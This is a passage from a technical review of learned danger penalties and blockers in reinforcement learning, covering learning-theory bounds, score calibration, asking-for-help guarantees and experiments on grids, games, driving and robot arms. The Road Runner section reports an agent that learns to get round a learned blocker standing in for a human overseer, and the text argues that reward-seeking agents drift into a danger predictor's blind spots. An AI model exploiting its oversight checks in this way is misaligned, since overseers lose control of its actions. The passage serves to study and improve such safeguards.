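Ordinary training made the model more dangerous, and neither larger penalties nor a constraint brought harm below its level before training. TAP reduced harm below that level, but the model still caused harm in two thirds of the hazardous cases. On a second benchmark, where the agent could ask for permission, TAP reduced the same model's violations from 31.2% to zero. The benefit varied between models. For OLMo-3-7B on SafeTask, harm fell only from 84.8% to 81.6%, while telling the untrained model to be careful reduced it to 80.0%.

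## What theory says about errors on unseen states

Learning theory can bound a danger predictor's errors if the predictor is used on the same kinds of states it was trained on. This is hard to ensure with a learned penalty because the agent's policy keeps changing, which changes the states it visits.

### A bound for an imperfect fear model

Lipton and colleagues assumed a perfect fear model when they proved that the penalty costs little reward. Their second theorem covers a fear model F̂ trained on N examples. It compares an agent trained with F̂ to one trained with the perfect model F. Let L be the difference between their average returns per step, with the correct penalties subtracted for both. With probability at least 1 − δ,

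L = O( λ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_plan) · (VC + log(1/δ))/N + (γ − γ_plan)/(1 − γ_plan) )

where O means "at most a constant times" and γ_plan is the discount factor used in training, which may be lower than the true γ. The *VC dimension*, VC, is the size of the largest set of states that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. Suppose the only classifiers for Adventure Seeker are thresholds, which call every position above some point dangerous. They can label any single position either way. With two positions, though, no threshold makes the lower one dangerous and the higher one safe, so the VC dimension is 1. Neural networks are far more flexible, and their VC dimension tends to grow with the number of weights.

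If γ_plan equals γ, the second term disappears and the bound is proportional to λ/N, so doubling the samples halves it. A lower γ_plan shrinks the first term but adds the second. Ignoring constants, this lowers the bound overall only when the first term is already above 1, the most reward the agent can earn per step.

The proof, with γ_plan equal to γ, has three main steps:

1. With enough samples, F̂ is wrong on at most a small share e of the states the agent visits.
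2. Each error changes the penalty by at most λ, so F̂ misjudges a policy's average return by at most λe.
3. The agent picks the policy that looks best under F̂. It may overrate that policy by λe and underrate the better one by λe, so it loses at most 2λe.

At λ = 40, an error rate of 1% allows a loss of 0.8. The agent could lose most of its reward or spend an extra 2% of its steps in danger states, since 40 × 0.02 = 0.8. The theorem doesn't limit the number of catastrophes.

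### How many samples are enough

For the error rate in step 1, Lipton and colleagues use

e ≤ 3200 (VC + log(1/δ)) / N

With a VC dimension of 500 and δ = 0.05, an error rate of 1% requires 3200 × 503 / 0.01, or about 161 million samples. The Cart-Pole runs lasted only millions of steps.

The figure is so large mainly because of the constant. Lipton and colleagues cite Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, who proved a bound of this form with a constant of 1,800. But his proof is for a majority vote among many classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data, and the fear model is a single classifier. Hanneke also gives an older bound that covers any single classifier that fits all its training data:

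e ≤ (2/N) [ VC log₂(2eN/VC) + log₂(2/δ) ]

(The e inside the logarithm is 2.718….) In the same example, this bound requires only about 1.4 million samples. The extra logarithm makes the bound worse for very large N, but the much smaller constant matters more here.

Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that a vote among three classifiers, each trained on a separate third of the data, achieves the best possible rate. Their constant is ten million, which would put the requirement at about 500 billion samples. Such constants make the proofs work but don't indicate how much data a real fear model needs. A lower bound that Hanneke quotes implies that some problems with this VC dimension need at least about 1,560 samples for 1% error with 99% confidence.

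A 1% error rate is a weak guarantee when dangerous states are rare. If one state in 1,000 is dangerous, a model that classifies every state as safe has an error rate of only 0.1%.

### Which states the samples come from

All these bounds assume that some classifier in the available class labels every state correctly. The fear model's labels break this assumption because the same slight tilt in Cart-Pole can appear in both buffers, and no classifier can fit both labels. More data then reduces the error only to that of the best available classifier. The bounds also assume independent samples, but successive states in a run are nearly identical, so a million frames contain much less information than a million independent examples.

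A more serious problem is that the training data for F̂ come from earlier policies, while the proof uses the error rate on states visited by the final policy. The final policy is trained with F̂, so it doesn't exist when those data are collected.

Samples from the final policy wouldn't be enough either, because step 3 also needs F̂ to be accurate on the states that the better policy would visit, and the proof doesn't establish this. Suppose the robot vacuum must cross three safe landing tiles to reach a room where it would earn 1 per step, and the fear model wrongly gives each tile a score of 1. At λ = 40 and γ = 0.99, the false penalties total about 119 and the room is worth about 97, so the robot stays in the hall and earns nothing. The fear model makes no errors on the states the robot visits, so the theorem implies that the robot loses nothing, but it actually loses the 97 it could have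 earned in the room.

### When the policy moves

In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues consider a fear model that keeps learning. Each new version trains on states visited under the previous version, but the agent then uses it on the states that the new policy visits. This adds a term to the bound:

λ/(1 − γ_plan) · Σ |ω_new(s) − ω_old(s)|

where ω(s) is the share of steps the agent spends in state s. (For continuous states, the sum is an integral.)

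If 1% of the robot's steps shift from the hall to the landing, the sum is 0.02, because the hall loses 1% and the landing gains 1%. At λ = 40 and γ_plan = γ = 0.99, the multiplier λ/(1 − γ) is 4,000, so the extra term is 80. The total discounted reward in this task is at most 100. The multiplier is large because each wrong score can change the reward by λ, and the errors add up over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. The loss L is an average per step, so the term should include a factor of 1 − γ, which the appendix leaves out. With that factor, the term is 0.8, which is still most of the reward available per step.

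N does not appear in this term, so more samples don't reduce it. A billion visits to the hall could make the fear model perfect there and still provide no information about the landing. The term shrinks only if the policy changes less between updates. Lipton and colleagues expect these changes to get smaller as training continues, but they don't prove it, and the churn in DQN policies makes it unsafe to assume.

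The extra term is pessimistic because it treats every newly visited state as a possible error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a finer bound from research on *domain adaptation*, the problem of using a model on data unlike its training data. The error on the new data is at most the error on the training data, plus a measure of how far the two sets of data differ, plus the error of the best single classifier for both. The measure of difference counts only changes that could make two of the available classifiers disagree. For example, if every available classifier ignores the colour of the carpet, changing that colour does not increase the measure.

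The error of the best shared classifier can be large even if the states look exactly the same. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that removing all visible differences may therefore not be enough. For example, suppose a gate blocks the stairs by day and is open at night, and the predictor's only input is the robot's position. The top step is safe in the daytime data and dangerous at night, so no such predictor can be right about both.

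No guarantee is possible for states where the predictor has no training data. Suppose two flats are identical except that only one has a railing on the balcony. A robot that has never been near the balcony has the same data in both flats, and therefore the same predictor. Whatever score the predictor gives the balcony is wrong in one of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* states this as a general impossibility result. It also describes a newer approach in which the learner may withhold predictions if the new data look too different from its training data.

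### What a fear score of 0.9 means

The half-and-half batches that preserve old accidents also inflate the fear model's scores. Let p be the true share of danger states. If the model gives a state the score F, the true probability that the state is dangerous is

risk = pF / [ pF + (1 − p)(1 − F) ]

If one state in 1,000 is dangerous and the score is 0.9, this is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0999), or about 0.9%. Other scores convert as follows:

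| Fear score | Risk if 1 state in 100 is dangerous | Risk if 1 state in 1,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

Medical researchers have found the same distortion in practice. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of methods for rebalancing data, cites a test of 1,566 prediction models on health records. Rebalancing made the models overestimate risk and generally didn't help them distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

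The inflated scores still rank states in the right order. A blocker can therefore compensate with a higher threshold, but a penalty depends on the size of the score. Reducing λ doesn't solve the problem, because the distortion isn't a constant factor. In the last column of the table, the score roughly doubles from 0.5 to 0.99, but the risk rises ninetyfold.

This extra caution helps when λ is too small for the harm at stake. Suppose the true harm of a fall is 1,000, cleaning a dusty tile is worth 1, and the risk of a fall is 0.9%. The expected harm is about 9, so the robot should leave the tile. At λ = 40, a penalty based on the true risk would be only 0.36, and the robot would clean the tile. The inflated score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 36, which keeps the robot away. If the true harm of a fall were 40, the expected harm would be only 0.36, and the same penalty would make the robot skip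 a tile worth cleaning. False alarms also slow learning. *SEVI* (2026), which trains safety critics for robots, warns that too many false alarms can suppress useful exploration.

The inflation does the most harm when every option is dangerous, because the fear model distinguishes well between low risks but hardly at all between high ones. A route with a 9% risk scores 0.99 and one with a 50% risk scores 0.999. At λ = 40, their penalties are 39.6 and 39.96, so a single dusty tile on the riskier route is enough to make the robot choose it.

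A designer could convert each score to a true risk before computing the penalty, using the sizes of the two buffers to estimate p. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that a similar correction works when rebalancing only discards some of the common examples, but fails for a method that creates artificial rare ones. Intrinsic fear uses only real states, so the correction should mostly work. Some overestimation may remain, because *Tipping the Balance* (2026) describes clinical models that still overestimated risk after standard recalibration. The designer would also have to raise λ to match the actual harm of a catastrophe, because the corrected scores would be much lower.

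Neither the inflation nor the correction protects against errors on unfamiliar states. The score depends on the ratio of how often a state appears in the danger buffer to how often it appears in the safe buffer. For a balcony that appears in neither buffer, this ratio is zero divided by zero, so the data don't determine a score.

### Why a learner has to keep asking

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether a learner can avoid catastrophe altogether when it may consult a *mentor*, such as a human driver supervising an automated car. At each step, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the action they would take. Each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities across all steps is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The learner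 never observes the probabilities. Its *regret* is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

They also assume *local generalisation*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

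where L is now a constant that sets how quickly advice becomes unreliable with distance.

Even with this assumption, the main result is negative. If the share of steps on which the learner asks for help falls to zero over time, its worst-case regret approaches 1. There are always environments where a perfectly safe mentor exists, but the learner must either keep asking for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the learner knows every situation in advance.

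The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions has no risk and the other is slightly risky, and the learner can't use advice about one section to choose correctly in another. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1 and situations spread evenly between 0 and 1. The learner asks no questions about at least 9,000 sections, so it can only guess there. About half its guesses are wrong, so it takes the risky action on around 450,000 steps. Each of these actions has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and the average is 1 in 40,000. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about e^(−450,000/40,000), which is less than 1 in 70,000.

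The number of sections has to grow faster than the number of questions, or the learner could ask about every section. It also has to grow more slowly than the number of steps, because otherwise local generalisation would make each wrong action almost harmless. With a million sections, the learner in this example would still have a chance of nearly 90%.

This result is a worst case, and real dangers may follow simpler patterns. In the proof, the safe action can change arbitrarily from one section to the next, so the set of possible mentor policies gets more complex as the number of steps grows.

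### When asking is enough

Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by limiting that complexity. They assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension, and that situations aren't too concentrated in any small region. (A stricter measure of complexity, the Littlestone dimension, removes the need for the second condition.) Their algorithm has three parts:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and usually picks one at random according to the weights.
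2. It asks the mentor at random from time to time and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.
3. It also asks whenever the mentor has never recommended the chosen policy's action in a similar enough situation.

The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit the harm from each mistake. Both the regret and the share of steps with a question approach zero as the planned number of steps grows.

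Avoiding catastrophe is easier when the agent has no other goal. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that must also earn reward in an environment with irreversible states and no resets. They illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has tried neither action can't tell which is which, but it can solve the problem by asking a mentor one question. Under assumptions similar to those of the earlier result, the new algorithm's average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often.

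The guaranteed limit on the total risk of catastrophe falls slowly as the number of steps grows. With one-dimensional states, a VC dimension of 1 and L = 1, and ignoring unknown constants, the learner makes a few hundred mistakes over a million steps. Each adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so the limit on the total is about a third. Over a trillion steps, the limit is about 0.02.

The share of steps with a question falls much more slowly when states have more dimensions, because the mentor's answers have to cover a larger space. With n dimensions and T steps, it scales as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, that is about 3% for one dimension, 53% for ten and 93% for a hundred. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, although a compact description of the scene might have far fewer. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce the number of questions considerably.

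The method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, and the paper acknowledges that reliably detecting unfamiliar states is still a major open problem. The local generalisation assumption can also be demanding. The mentor may advise the robot to move forward when it is one tile before the top of the stairs, but the same advice at the top step would be disastrous. The assumption can still hold if L is large, but the regret bound grows in proportion to L. Without local generalisation or some substitute, the guarantee is impossible even for a simple class of policies, because a single mistake could be fatal.

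### An agent with only its own predictor

An agent that relies only on a fear model never asks for help, so it can't have a general guarantee of this kind. The impossibility result doesn't apply directly to intrinsic fear during training, though, because those agents restart after a catastrophe and can learn from it, for example by falling off the edge of the hill. A robot in a real flat may not be able to restart after a fall.

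Penalising unfamiliar states, as Hu and colleagues do in their driving system, is a partial substitute for asking for help. The penalty can keep the agent close to familiar states, but it doesn't indicate which unfamiliar ones are safe, so the agent may never enter a harmless room. If the agent does reach an unfamiliar state, every available action may carry a similar penalty, in which case the penalty doesn't help it choose a safe one.

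According to Plaut and colleagues, existing guarantees for learning agents rely on recoverable errors, prior knowledge of what is safe, or outside help. Intrinsic fear meets the first condition in a simulator, but not where mistakes can't be undone. A designer who wants a guarantee there needs something else, such as a policy already known to be safe or a person who can take over.

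## What tests on unseen states have found

Experiments can measure how often a real danger predictor is wrong in a new place, which theory can't predict. Most experiments use the predictor to block actions, raise an alarm or choose between planned routes, and only a few subtract its score from the reward. This difference matters because a blocker can still block actions when the agent enters a new building, whereas a penalty acts only during training. An agent that stops learning before it enters the building has to rely on behavior it learned elsewhere.

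### New grids and new levels

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* tested whether agents avoid a known danger in layouts they have not seen. Each environment was a 5 × 5 grid with one lava square and one goal. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping into the lava, and either ended the episode. A DQN trained for a million episodes on a fixed set of grids, then had one attempt at each new grid with no further learning. In the harder version, it saw only part of the map at first and uncovered the rest as it moved.

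Agents that played perfectly on their training grids could still walk into lava on new ones. The plain DQN did so even after training on 1,000 grids. When it failed to reach the goal, it often ended up in the lava instead of harmlessly running out of time.

Averaging the Q-values of nine separately trained DQNs reduced these accidents. In one example grid, one network rated the move into the lava highest, but the average of all nine did not. A catastrophe classifier, trained on recorded training moves to predict which ones end in lava, also helped. On a new grid, it checked the DQN's preferred action and, if the predicted risk was too high, moved on to the next best. If it rejected every action, the episode ended.

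The classifier reduced accidents even with very few training grids. After training on more than 100 grids, however, the agent with the classifier solved fewer new grids than the plain DQN. The researchers suspect this was because false alarms ended some episodes too early.

The classifier blocked actions without changing the reward, so only part of this result applies to penalties. It suggests that a small network can recognise nearby lava in a new layout. A penalty based on the same scores would therefore mostly fall on moves into lava, as long as the agent was still learning. But the result doesn't show that the penalty would produce a policy that is safe on new grids. The DQN had already lost a point each time it stepped into lava during training, and it still didn't reliably avoid lava there.

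The second test used CoinRun, a game in which a player runs and jumps through randomly generated levels to reach a coin. The researchers removed every hazard except lava and trained five agents with PPO on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. Combining the five agents, by vote or by averaging, did not significantly reduce catastrophes on new levels. The researchers tested the blocking classifier only in the grids, not in CoinRun.

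They also tested whether the agents could predict a fall, so that a person could step in. Their warning score was

U = αμ + βσ

where μ is the average of the five agents' value estimates, σ is the standard deviation of those estimates, and α and β are weights. On 1,000 new levels, it was much easier to predict a fall one step ahead than a fall within ten steps. Including the disagreement σ helped most with one-step predictions by agents that had trained on only 10 levels.

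The likely explanation is that falls in CoinRun become unavoidable in mid-jump. In the grids, the lava is always one move away from the mistake, but a CoinRun player who jumps badly lands in the lava several steps later. The warnings are most accurate one step before landing, when it is too late for a person or a blocker to prevent the fall. Before the jump, the player can still avoid the fall, but the predictor has to work out where the jump will end. A penalty based on the late warnings could still help during training, but only if the agent learned to connect the penalty with the jump several steps earlier.

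### How a policy finds the predictor's mistakes

In the grids, the DQN finished training before the classifier was added, so it couldn't learn which dangerous moves the classifier missed. In HIRL, where a blocker takes over from a human overseer, the agent keeps learning while the blocker is in place. Saunders and colleagues found that this continued learning can defeat the blocker.

In the game Road Runner, the goal was for the agent never to lose a life on the first level. But a player who dies at the right moment repeats part of that level, where points are easier to get than on the next one. The first version of the blocker prevented the usual way of exploiting this, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The blocker did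 not prevent this, probably because that position was unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it:

| Blocker | Deaths per frame | Average frames between deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 |
| First version | 0.002 | 500 |
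| After label corrections | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

The corrections cut the death rate by a factor of 20, which suggests that bad labels had caused much of the problem. The corrected blocker still failed to prevent some deaths.

Any learned danger score can fail in this way when an agent seeks reward. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous ways for the robot vacuum to take a shortcut across the landing, and the predictor detects 990 of them. The robot loses reward whenever it tries one of those, so it stops. The other ten give it the reward for the shortcut without a penalty, so training reinforces whichever of them it happens to find. Eventually the robot may use one of the ten every time. The predictor would then miss every danger the robot meets, even though it would catch 99% of dangers in a random sample. Gao and colleagues' cost estimates were probably too low for a similar reason.

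A penalty doesn't avoid this problem. The HIRL agent also received a penalty whenever the blocker rejected an action, so in the corner of the screen it escaped both the block and the penalty. Intrinsic fear has the advantage that its fear model keeps learning. After the agent had died in the corner a few times, the danger buffer would contain those states and the penalty would start to apply there. These deaths do no harm in a game, but a physical robot would need to have real accidents before its fear model could correct the error.

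### The cost of more labels

A person could keep labelling new states as the policy changes, but this gets more expensive as the agent gets safer. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time needed as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs to check one frame, ρ is the number of frames the person has to check for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs.

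In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to review each frame, one frame in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, and the blocker needed 120 examples of such attempts. Collecting them takes 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or a little over four hours. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes and attempted one only about every 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples from this agent would take 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break.

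Pong's forbidden zone was also an unusually simple danger. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room where it could fall. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames.

They suggest calling the person only when the agent is near danger or somewhere unfamiliar. But the program that triggers the call would have to detect every new kind of danger, which is the original problem.

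### Learning from weaker agents' failures

Failures are easier to collect from the agent's own early training, when it fails more often. These failures help only if a skilled agent fails in the same situations as a less skilled one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, using a simulated racing car that could hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that could fall over. After training for about 300,000 episodes, the typical humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes, far too rarely to train a predictor on the finished agent alone.

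They instead trained a predictor on failures from the later part of training, leaving out the very beginning. It took the starting conditions as input, meaning the shape of the track or the humanoid's pose. It also took the stage of training and, where the agent had added random noise to its actions, the amount of noise. To find a failure of the finished agent, the researchers drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. These are the median numbers of episodes they needed, over five agents:

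| Method | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting conditions | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Starting conditions with the highest predicted risk | 5 | 33 |

For individual agents, the median improvement was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The researchers also replayed the starting poses that had caused falls during training, which typically took about 10,000 episodes. For one humanoid agent, none of the old poses caused a fall. The predictor had therefore learned something about difficult poses in general and had not only memorized particular ones.

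The predictor also helped to estimate how often an agent fails. The researchers tested starting conditions that the predictor rated as risky more often, then corrected the estimate for this. For the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The predictor is unlikely to have missed a large share of the failures, because that would have made the estimates unreliable.

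These results support intrinsic fear's practice of keeping old danger states, at least for tasks where failures stay similar as the agent improves. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method would not be enough if a finished agent failed in completely different ways than earlier versions did.

However, searching for failures requires less accuracy from a predictor than penalising them does. A search only needs states to be ranked correctly, so the predictor was very useful even though the pose with the highest predicted risk out of 10,000 led to a fall only about once in 33 attempts. A penalty also needs scores of the right size, and a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the risk for a stronger one. These agents also never trained against the predictor, so unlike the Road Runner agent, they had no incentive to find its mistakes.

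### Planning around predicted collisions

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, compared several danger signals on a simulated robot that had to cross an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The obstacles were in new random positions each time, so every test used an unfamiliar layout. At each step, a planner generated 50 possible sequences of ten moves, used a learned model to predict where each would lead, and chose the one with the lowest cost:

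cost = distance to the goal + λ × risk

(There was also a small charge for large movements.) Wang kept the model and the planner the same and changed only the risk signal. Each collision rate comes from 200 episodes:

| Risk signal | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the learned model | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
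| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Penalising uncertainty seemed to make the robot less safe, as collisions rose from 52 to 68. If the two sets of episodes were independent, a gap that large could arise by chance about one time in twelve, so the evidence that the penalty didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

The uncertainty signal measured how much several models disagreed about the robot's next state. It was highest in open areas where the models had little data, and it barely correlated with how close the robot was to an obstacle (0.11). Near moving obstacles, the correlation was slightly negative because the models could predict the robot's next state well there. Avoiding uncertainty could therefore push the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps. This is a concern for Hu and colleagues' driving system, whose fear signal is partly model uncertainty.

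Uncertainty may be more useful when the models are predicting danger itself. In CoinRun, the helpful disagreement was about how well the agent would do. Ju and colleagues trained five safety critics for a four-legged robot and show one run in which the critics disagreed most when the predicted safety dropped sharply. This fits the explanation, though a single run is only an illustration.

The learned collision predictor in Wang's test was a small neural network trained on about 50,000 moves, each labelled by whether the next step ended in a collision. Its AUC (area under the ROC curve) was 0.97. AUC is the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen dangerous example higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

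With this predictor, collisions fell from 26% to 14%, nearly a halving, although Wang calls it a reduction by an order of magnitude. The robot still crashed in 28 of 200 episodes, even though the predictor's AUC was close to perfect.

One reason may be that the labels covered only the next step, and the predictor reacted most strongly just before contact. The planner summed the scores over ten predicted steps, so a late reaction could still count against a route, but only if the model predicted the robot's path accurately. The AUC also covers all recorded states, most of which are probably easy to classify because nothing is nearby. The planner had to compare similar routes from the same position, which is harder.

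The AUC is surprisingly high for the inputs described. According to the paper, the predictor received only the robot's position, heading and speed, and the proposed action. Because the obstacles were in new random places each time, this shouldn't be enough to predict collisions so well, so the description may leave out an input. The distance signal did use the observed positions of the obstacles, which the planner needed most.

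These planning penalties changed which route the robot chose at that moment, but no policy learned from them, so the experiment doesn't test whether a penalty has lasting effects. Wang also limits the conclusion to tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and a small change can turn a safe move into a crash. Penalising uncertainty may work better when the agent can see everything and outcomes change smoothly.

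### Unfamiliar ground and unfamiliar tasks

Ju and colleagues trained their safety critic only on flat ground. On uneven ground, it missed more than twice as large a share of falls as on flat ground, while its false alarms became slightly rarer. The extra errors were therefore the more dangerous kind, in which the critic scores a falling robot as safe. A penalty based on these scores would be too small on unfamiliar ground, where it is most needed. Ju and colleagues calculated these rates from only the last five steps before a fall, or a tenth of a second, so the critic missed these falls even when they were about to happen.

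Failure monitors for robot arms have a similar problem with new tasks. *ReAP* (2026) trained several monitors on seven household tasks and tested them on three others. Their scores on the new tasks were close together, and *ReAP* concludes that transfer between tasks is still difficult. The researchers also used some runs of the new tasks to set the alarm thresholds, which an agent facing a completely new task couldn't do.

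Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, need no failure data. Their alarm goes off only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its policy is also very uncertain about the next action. They set both thresholds using a few successful runs. Requiring both signs should reduce false alarms in places that are new but harmless. The method only raises an alarm, but a penalty could use the same rule.

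### Penalised drivers in new traffic

The driving tests of Hu and colleagues come closer to the question, because two of their methods learn to avoid predicted danger. Comparing the collision rates on the 400 Waymo scenes they trained on with those on the 100 test scenes shows how much of the benefit carried over:

| Method | Ordinary, training scenes | Ordinary, new scenes | Dangerous, training scenes | Dangerous, new scenes |
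|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 18.9% | 21.2% | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL | 9.8% | 12.4% | 24.7% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 4.8% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 13.2% |

Every method had more collisions in new scenes than in training scenes, and SAGE's collision rate in ordinary traffic nearly doubled. SAGE had about a quarter as many collisions as SAC, which has no fear signal, in the ordinary training scenes and about two fifths as many in the new ones, so most of the benefit carried over.

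SAGE also learned from an expert, so FNI-RL, which predicts fear without one, is a better guide to the effect of the penalty. In new ordinary scenes, FNI-RL had a little over half as many collisions as SAC. But it also learns a model of its environment, which SAC doesn't, so the fear signal may not account for the whole difference. The new scenes were also similar in kind to the old ones, since they came from the same collection.

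When Hu and colleagues made a bigger change in their simulated test by switching the cars to an unfamiliar route, both FNI-RL and SAC had clearly fewer successes and more collisions. SAGE's fear signal rose after the switch and the expert took over more often, which probably helped SAGE recover. FNI-RL had no expert, so its fear signal alone was not enough to prevent the drop.

### Subtracting predicted failure from the reward

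The cleanest comparison of agents with and without a learned penalty comes from a robot arm. Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *FIERCE*, trained it to put a peg in a hole and to stack cups. The arm first learned from successful examples and then improved through 300 attempts of its own at each task. A separate network, the evaluator, estimated the arm's progress and the probability that the attempt would fail. The reward combined the final result, a small charge for time, a potential-based bonus for progress and a penalty of β times the predicted failure. Setting β to 0 removed the penalty and left everything else in place:

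| Version | Peg in hole | Cup stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91% | 93% |
| No failure penalty (β = 0) | 82% | 88% |
| Evaluator frozen after first adapting to the task | 83% | 89% |
| Evaluator not adapted to the task at the start | 77% | 85% |
| Evaluator ignores the proposed action | 78% | 84% |

The penalty raised the average success rate from 85% to 92%. Nearly all of this gain disappeared when the evaluator stopped learning while the policy continued to change, as one would expect if the policy was moving into states the evaluator misjudged. The last two versions did worse than no penalty, so a poor danger signal may be worse than none. These comparisons isolate the penalty's effect less well than the one for β, because each change also affected the progress estimates.

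The evidence is still limited because Tan and colleagues trained each version only once per task and don't fully document how many test attempts each success rate is based on. With 100 attempts per version, a gap of nine percentage points would be only borderline evidence of a real difference. A failure in these tests also means an unfinished task, such as a peg that misses the hole, not a catastrophe, so the penalty may have improved the arm's skill without making it safer.

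They tested the evaluator's failure predictions on unfamiliar tasks separately, in simulation. Its AUC was 0.82 using the highest score from each run, but only 0.69 halfway through a run, meaning that it scored a failing run higher than a successful one about 69% of the time at that point. The lower figure is more relevant to a penalty, which has to discourage bad actions while the agent can still recover. No policy was trained on these unfamiliar tasks. In the full method, the evaluator had already adapted to the peg and cup tasks.

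None of these experiments trains the same agent with and without a danger penalty and then counts catastrophes in environments that are new to both the agent and the predictor. The lava grids would be an easy place to do this. Researchers could train one DQN with the classifier's score subtracted from its reward and another without, then test each on new grids with and without the blocker. This would show whether the policy had learned from the penalty to avoid lava in new places or still needed the classifier to block its moves. A longer experiment could let both agents keep training on the new grids, to see whether the penalised one finds dangerous moves that the classifier misses.
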